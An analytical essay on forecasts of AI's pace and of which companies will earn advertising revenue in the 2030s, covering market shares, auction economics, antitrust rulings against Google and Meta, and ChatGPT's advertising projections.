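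On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, and patients will benefit sooner only if somebody redesigns the testing process. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

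The history of earlier platforms mostly supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that AI's effects will arrive slowly, since organisations were slow to adapt to electric motors and smartphones. But those technologies couldn't reorganise a workplace themselves, and the AI Futures Project predicts AI that could. Since 2022, forecasters who expected AI capabilities to improve slowly have been less accurate than those who expected faster progress.

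Both sides could be right for a while, if AI research is automated in 2027 but hospitals work much as they do now for another ten years. Both expect new benchmark records, more users and more mathematical proofs, so these would be weak evidence for either side. The observations below would be more informative.

| What to watch | If AI soon overcomes the bottlenecks | If people and organisations set the pace |
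|---|---|---|
| Expert reviews of research papers written by AI alone | Reviewers start accepting them regularly in 2027 | They keep rejecting them while scores on checkable tasks rise |
| Skill in fields where feedback is slow or unclear | It catches up within months of AI research becoming automatic | It lags by years |
| Finished software per engineer | It rises about as fast as the amount of code | Reviewing and testing absorb most of the gain |
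| Time from a promising drug to an approved one | It falls soon after AI outperforms scientists | It falls only where regulators and hospitals change their procedures |

Some evidence already supports the third row. AI Forecast Ledger cites an October 2026 report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Companies may automate that review, so the trend over the next two years matters more than this one result.

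The end of 2027 will be a less decisive test of AI forecasts than it might seem. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and another gives 5%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.9 to one (0.95 divided by 0.5).

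## What can be forecast about who will earn advertising revenue in the 2030s?

Total advertising spending is fairly predictable a few years ahead. The share that will pass through AI systems is much less certain, and it is harder still to forecast which companies will collect the revenue. Three companies already earn most advertising revenue outside China, so a forecast has to start with them.

### Who earns the money now

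WPP Media, which buys advertising space for large brands, publishes a widely quoted count of the market. Its *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts the combined share of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Amazon at 57.6% of advertising revenue outside China. Five years earlier their share was 43.8%, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP*.

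China has about a fifth of the world market, so the same three companies have roughly 46% of advertising worldwide. Their revenues give a similar share. In 2025 Google earned $294.7 billion from advertising and Meta $196.2 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Projects Steep Advertising Growth, Targeting $100 Billion by 2030*. Mobile Marketing Reads' *AI boom and shifting search habits* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at nearly $18 billion for a single quarter. If Amazon earned that much every quarter, the three companies earned about $560 billion in the year, or 47% of a world total of about $1.19 trillion.

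People quote many other market shares, often without saying which market they mean. For example, Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, gives Google and Meta more than half of the market, but means only digital advertising.

| Sellers or format | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta and Amazon | 57.6% | All advertising outside China |
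| The 25 largest sellers | About 75% | All advertising worldwide |
| Social media | 34.5% | All advertising worldwide, except US political |
| Search, including AI search | About 21% | All advertising worldwide, except US political |
| Google and Meta | Over 50% | Digital advertising |

Six of the world's ten largest sellers of advertising are now Chinese: ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba, Tencent, PDD, JD and Kuaishou. The other four are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Disney and Comcast have dropped off the list, which no longer includes any traditional media company.

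### How the forecast for 2026 rose

WPP Media raised its forecast of global advertising growth in 2026 twice between December 2025 and December 2026. The December 2025 forecast was 7.1%, which was already an upward revision (Scott-Dawkins, 2025, *This Year Next Year December 2025*), and the latest is 11% (Business Quarter, 2026, *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%*).

| Forecast published | Growth in 2026 | AI search advertising, 2026 | AI search advertising, 2030 |
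|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7.1% | No estimate | No estimate |
| June 2026 | 8.9% | $5.1 billion | Over $100 billion |
| December 2026 | 11% | $9.8 billion | Over $120 billion |

WPP Media's forecast for 2026 rose by more than the change in growth rates suggests, because the company also raised its figure for 2025. In December 2025 it put that year's total at $1.14 trillion and expected 7.1% growth, which would have brought 2026 to about $1.22 trillion. Its latest forecast implies about $1.32 trillion, 8% more. Half of the difference comes from faster growth and half from the higher 2025 figure. An 8% error in a year is small compared with the errors in forecasts of mobile advertising, but it is more than the growth WPP Media had expected.

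Other forecasts were also too low. The research firm WARC, which defines the market differently, has forecast a total of $1.34 trillion. MediaPost's *Global Ad Composite Rises On WARC Upgrade* (2026) reports that WARC had raised its growth forecast twice in less than a year. The advisory firm Madison & Wall now also expects 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, since they all use the same company accounts.

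WPP Media attributes much of the growth to the AI investment boom. AI companies advertise heavily, and other businesses use AI to advertise more efficiently. Advertising's share of world GDP is now the highest since WPP Media's records began in 1999, above its peak in the 2000 boom, which ended when internet start-ups ran out of money. WPP Media argues that advertisers now pay for measurable results instead of speculative brand-building. That is probably true of a shoe shop buying clicks, but less clearly true of an AI company spending its investors' money to win users.

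### Why a few sellers collect so much

Google, Meta and Amazon sell most of their advertising by auction. In a typical search auction, an advertiser bids an amount per click, and the seller multiplies the bid by the chance that someone will click. Suppose one shoe shop bids $2 and has a 5% chance of a click, while another bids $3 and has a 3% chance. The first bid is worth 10 cents each time the advertisement appears and the second 9 cents, so the first shop wins. It pays just enough to stay ahead, which is 9 cents divided by 5%, or $1.80 a click.

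Auctions favour a seller that already has many advertisers. Imagine that all advertisements are equally likely to get a click, and that a click is worth anything from $0 to $3 to each bidder, with every value equally likely. The winner pays what the runner-up would have paid. With *n* bidders, the average price is

$3 × (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

The average price of a click is $1 with two bidders, $2 with five and $2.50 with eleven. A small search engine with two bidders would therefore earn 40% as much from the same click as a large one with eleven. The large one can spend the difference on a better product, which attracts more users and then more bidders. This is a case of increasing returns, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

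User data matter because they help predict who will click or buy. If an ad seller can find people who are twice as likely to buy running shoes, a shoe shop can afford to pay twice as much to reach each of them.

Large sellers can also more easily prove that advertisements work. Suppose 1% of people buy a product without seeing an advertisement and 1.1% buy it after seeing one. An experiment would need about 160,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Meta can run such a test in an afternoon, while a local newspaper may not have that many readers. Axios cites better measurement as one reason brands are willing to spend more, and notes that digital advertising has attracted millions of small and medium-sized businesses.

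A court has examined default placement more closely than the other causes. Most people use whichever search engine comes with their phone or browser. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying phone makers, mobile operators and browser developers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. His later ruling on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), explains that these contracts kept rivals from collecting the searches they needed to improve. The causes therefore reinforce each other, because default placement brings in more searches, the data from those searches lead advertisers to bid more, and the added revenue pays for the next default contract.

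### Three changes since 2018

In April 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. A games company that bought installations through Facebook then found it harder to tell which advertisement each player had come from. Facebook's owner, Meta, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, and its advertising revenue fell by 1% that year, to about $114 billion. Meta then rebuilt much of its targeting around what people did inside its own apps, and by 2025 its advertising revenue was 70% higher than in 2022.

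Apple's rule threatened retailers less, because they already knew what their customers bought. A supermarket that shows someone an advertisement for coffee can check its own sales records to see whether that person bought any. PPC Land reports WPP Media's estimate that "commerce" advertising, most of it sold by retailers, reached $178.2 billion in 2025 and overtook television for the first time. *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year* (Faisal, 2026) puts the estimate for 2026 at $201.3 billion. That is growth of 11.9%, barely faster than the market as a whole, so retailers' easiest growth may be over.

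ByteDance brought TikTok to the United States in 2018. Facebook had built its feed around people's friends, which protected it from newcomers because a new network wouldn't have those friends on it. TikTok recommended videos by predicting what each person would watch, so people could use it without having friends there. By early 2025, more than 170 million Americans used it every month. Meta responded with short recommended videos, and social advertising is still growing faster than the market, by 21.5% in 2026.

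The combined share of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon rose by 14 percentage points in five years, although someone who foresaw all of these changes in 2018 could reasonably have expected the leading companies to lose share. Meta faced a serious rival and lost much of its data, and thousands of shops started selling advertisements. But Meta copied TikTok's format, Amazon gained more than any other retailer, and much of the loss in revenue fell on television and newspapers.

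### What two judges said about prediction

In 2025, Judge Mehta had to decide how to restore competition in search, which meant predicting how AI would affect it. He complained in his ruling that a court usually settles disputes about the past, but here had to "gaze into a crystal ball and look to the future".

Expert opinion changed quickly. No witness at the 2023 trial testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, although ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users by the time the trial ended. At the 2025 remedies hearing, the first witness described AI as an emerging competitor. Judge Mehta found that chatbots were still not close to replacing search engines, but that the industry expected them to become more like search engines over time.

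The uncertainty affected the remedies. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for placement, but he banned exclusive contracts, including for its AI products. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and disclose material changes to its advertising auctions. Google had asked for a three-year judgment, and the government had asked for up to ten years. Mondaq reports that the final judgment, issued on 5 December 2025, set a six-year term. The rules will lapse in about early 2032 unless a court changes them, so a forecast for 2035 can't assume that they will still apply.

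The social media market changed during *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, sued Meta in 2020 for buying Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a minor network called MeWe. By the trial, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market, so Meta did not have a monopoly.

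Boasberg did not mention TikTok in his 2021 and 2022 rulings in the case. In his 2025 opinion he called it Meta's "fiercest rival", as Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) points out. If someone had forecast in 2020 that Meta would keep 80% of "personal social networking", nobody could sensibly score that forecast today. A share of all advertising revenue is safer to forecast, because it will still be meaningful if the categories merge.

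The opinion also attributes part of the change to smartphones, which 35% of Americans owned in 2011 and 91% in 2024. With a phone always at hand, people sent pictures to a group chat instead of posting them for many acquaintances, and faster, cheaper data let them watch video anywhere. Smartphones first made Facebook rich, then helped reduce the share of friends' posts in its feed. Predicting both effects in 2007 would have been very hard.

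### Advertising in AI assistants

Generative search advertising is advertising shown in or beside AI-written answers. WPP Media's estimate covers ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews (summaries above the search results), Google's chat-like AI Mode and similar products from the Chinese company Baidu, according to 凤凰网's *AI搜索广告迎来爆发期，WPP预计明年市场规模将达229亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. WPP Media puts this year's worldwide total at $9.8 billion, including $5.1 billion in China and $3.0 billion in the United States. In June, its worldwide estimate was $5.1 billion.

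OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers. In early December the company's finance chief said the rate had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). Faisal notes that OpenAI got the $3 billion figure by taking its revenue from one of the busiest shopping days of the year, about $8 million, and multiplying by 365.

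At these rates, advertising revenue for 2026 comes to roughly $0.8 billion, about a third of the $2.5 billion OpenAI had told investors to expect. The same forecast put revenue at $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030 (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

The $100 billion would come from 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 each. ChatGPT has a little over a billion weekly users, and even the Cyber Monday rate works out at only about $3 each. Reaching $100 billion would take less than three times as many users but twelve times as much revenue per user. This isn't impossible. Meta earned around $60 in 2025 for each of Facebook's 3 billion or so users, though some of that came from Instagram, and the mobile forecasts of 2010 were far too low mainly because forecasters underestimated what advertisers would pay per user. People also tell a chatbot directly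 what they want to buy, whereas Meta often has to guess.

It is hard to believe both OpenAI's forecast and WPP Media's. If the whole market is $120 billion in 2030, OpenAI would need five-sixths of it, leaving Google, which already has the advertisers, with only part of the rest. Google's search advertisements now appear inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a shop that buys them can reach people there without hiring anyone or learning a new system.

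Battelle estimates that OpenAI will earn about $0.5 billion in its first full year of advertising. Adjusted for inflation, that is three times what Google earned at the same stage and six times what Facebook earned. If OpenAI then grew as fast as Google did, it would earn about $33 billion in its fifth year, against a target of $100 billion. Battelle also thinks matching Google's growth will be difficult. Digital media received less than 5% of marketing budgets in 2001 but receives more than 70% of spending today, so OpenAI has to take money from companies that will fight to keep it.

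Peers, in *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*, asks how anyone can take OpenAI's revenue forecasts for 2030 seriously. WPP Media's own forecast has little more evidence behind it. According to AdExchanger, WPP Media forecaster Kate Scott-Dawkins noted that a new channel has no existing data to guide predictions.

### A forecast for 2030, in steps

WPP Media expects total advertising spending of $1.32 trillion in 2026 and growth of 8.5% in 2027, which would bring it to $1.43 trillion. If spending then grows at 6.3% a year, the five-year rate WPP Media forecast in December 2025, it will reach about $1.7 trillion in 2030. A recession that cut spending by 10% in 2028 would leave the 2030 total at about $1.45 trillion, even with normal growth afterwards, while growth of 9% a year after 2027 would raise it to $1.85 trillion. If spending reaches $1.7 trillion in 2030 and then grows by 4–8% a year, it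 will be between $2.1 trillion and $2.5 trillion in 2035.

WPP Media's forecast of $120 billion in advertising revenue passing through AI answers would be about 7% of the 2030 total. To show how far off such a forecast can be, the table multiplies the $120 billion by three ratios of outcome to forecast, taken from earlier forecasts for new kinds of advertising.

| If the forecast is as wrong as | Ratio | Generative search advertising in 2030 | Growth needed per year from 2026 |
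|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester in 1999, on online advertising worldwide | 0.4 | About $50 billion | 49% |
| No error | 1.0 | $120 billion | 87% |
| Credit Suisse in about 2010, on US mobile | 1.9 | About $230 billion | 120% |
| eMarketer in 2011, on US mobile | 4.7 | About $560 billion | 175% |

The range of $50 billion to $560 billion is only an illustration. A confidence interval would require a large set of comparable forecasts, and this record contains about a dozen, several from the same firm. They cover only two new markets, which are famous partly because the forecasts went wrong. The end points are also a choice, since using the most extreme ratios in the record, 0.33 and 5.0, would widen the range to between $40 billion and $600 billion.

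The size of the market makes the top of the range much less likely than the bottom. In 2011 eMarketer forecast that mobile would have only about 2% of American advertising in 2015, and mobile's actual share was still only about 11%. WPP Media already forecasts that AI answers will have 7% of the world market, and 4.7 times that would be a third. Social media has just over a third today, after about twenty years. WPP Media expects revenue from traditional search to peak at $298.6 billion in 2028 and fall to $249.9 billion by 2031. A third of the market, or $560 billion, would be more than all the search advertising, old and new, that it forecasts for 2030, so most of the extra would have to come from social media, retailers and television.

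American mobile advertising grew by 110% a year in its fastest four years, starting from $0.6 billion. If advertising revenue from AI answers grew at the same rate, it would reach about $190 billion in 2030, which seems a more sensible upper estimate than $560 billion.

Some of this money will be existing search spending under a new name. When Google puts its usual advertisement beside an AI summary, a shop may be paying Google for the same customer as before. The Media Leader reports that much of the growth in AI search is coming from traditional search budgets. WPP Media forecasts that AI and traditional search together will grow by about 8% a year to 2030, which would leave search with 22–23% of the world advertising market, up from 21% now.

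The third step is to estimate the share of the largest sellers. If nothing changes, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon will still have 58% of advertising outside China in 2030. Extending the trend of the past five years, with some slowing as the share approaches 100%, gives 68%. The midpoint is 63%, or about $860 billion of a $1.37 trillion market.

Suppose those three companies failed completely in AI answers, and other companies earned all the revenue from AI answers outside China, which we assume is three-quarters of the total.

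| Generative search advertising in 2030 | Top three's share if they earn none of it |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 61% |
| $120 billion | 59% |
| $560 billion | 44% |

These figures assume that the money comes from all sellers in proportion to their sales. If all of it came from the top three's existing sales, their share would be 56% in the middle case. So unless AI answers grow much faster than WPP Media expects, the leading companies would keep roughly their current share even after a total failure. In the extreme case, their share would return to its level of five years ago.

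A new company is very unlikely to join the three largest sellers of advertising outside China by 2030. Amazon is third, with about $70 billion a year, and growth of 15% a year would take it to about $140 billion. Even if OpenAI reached its own target of $100 billion, it would take third place only if Amazon's growth fell to about 7% a year.

There is more time for a change by 2035. Third place now takes about 8% of advertising outside China. A newcomer could reach that share if AI answers carried a quarter of all advertising and the newcomer won a third of it. If we give AI answers a 40% chance of carrying that much, and the newcomer a 25% chance of winning its third if they do, the probability is 10%. Allowing another 10% for a company that already sells advertising, such as ByteDance, brings the total to about 19%. All three inputs are judgments, and a reader could reasonably double one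 of them.

The historical record suggests a higher probability than the step-by-step estimate that a new company will join the top three. Facebook joined between 2006 and 2016, and Amazon between 2016 and 2026. A common rule of thumb adds one success and one failure to these two successes in two decades, which gives 3/4, or 75%. But two cases are very little evidence, and both companies grew while money was leaving print and television. If the historical record gets a quarter of the weight and the step-by-step estimate gets the rest, the combined probability is 33%. A probability between a fifth and a third seems reasonable for 2035, so the same three companies would probably still lead, though an analyst in 2007 might have made a similar forecast about Nokia, which later lost its lead in mobile phones.

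### What should change the forecast

The earliest useful check is advertising revenue from AI answers in 2027, which WPP Media forecasts at $22.9 billion. If the actual figure is twice that and then grows at the rate WPP Media expects, it will reach about $240 billion in 2030. But if traditional search revenue falls in 2027 by as much as revenue from AI answers exceeds its forecast, Google has probably just moved its advertisements from one to the other, and the forecast of who earns the revenue need not change.

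For OpenAI, revenue per weekly user in an ordinary month and the share of advertisers who come back are both better measures than a run rate taken from a shopping holiday. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several agencies complained in late August about not seeing results from ChatGPT advertisements. These complaints are weak evidence for now, because early mobile advertisements disappointed people too. If they continue through 2027 while prices fall, a forecast of $36 per user would be very hard to defend.

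Contracts for phones and browsers may reveal a change in who earns advertising revenue earlier than the revenue figures do. Google can no longer demand exclusivity or make its payments depend on a product staying in place for more than a year. A newcomer should immediately become more likely to enter the top three by advertising revenue if Apple or Samsung makes another company's assistant the default, and less likely if both keep choosing Google under the new rules.

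AI assistants that shop for people could make even the forecast of total advertising spending wrong. Faisal reports research by WPP Media in which people were 4.4 times more likely to buy when an AI agent helped them, though people who ask for help may already be closer to buying. A shop that wants an agent to choose its shoes might pay a commission on each sale instead of buying an advertisement, and some counts of advertising spending could leave that commission out. Some assistants may never carry advertisements. Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl commercial that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of them.

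Record ad revenue at Google would be weak evidence about who will earn advertising revenue in the 2030s. Nokia and BlackBerry were selling more smartphones than ever three years after the iPhone came out, and an advertiser moving its budget to a new system may keep paying for the old one until it trusts the new one's results.
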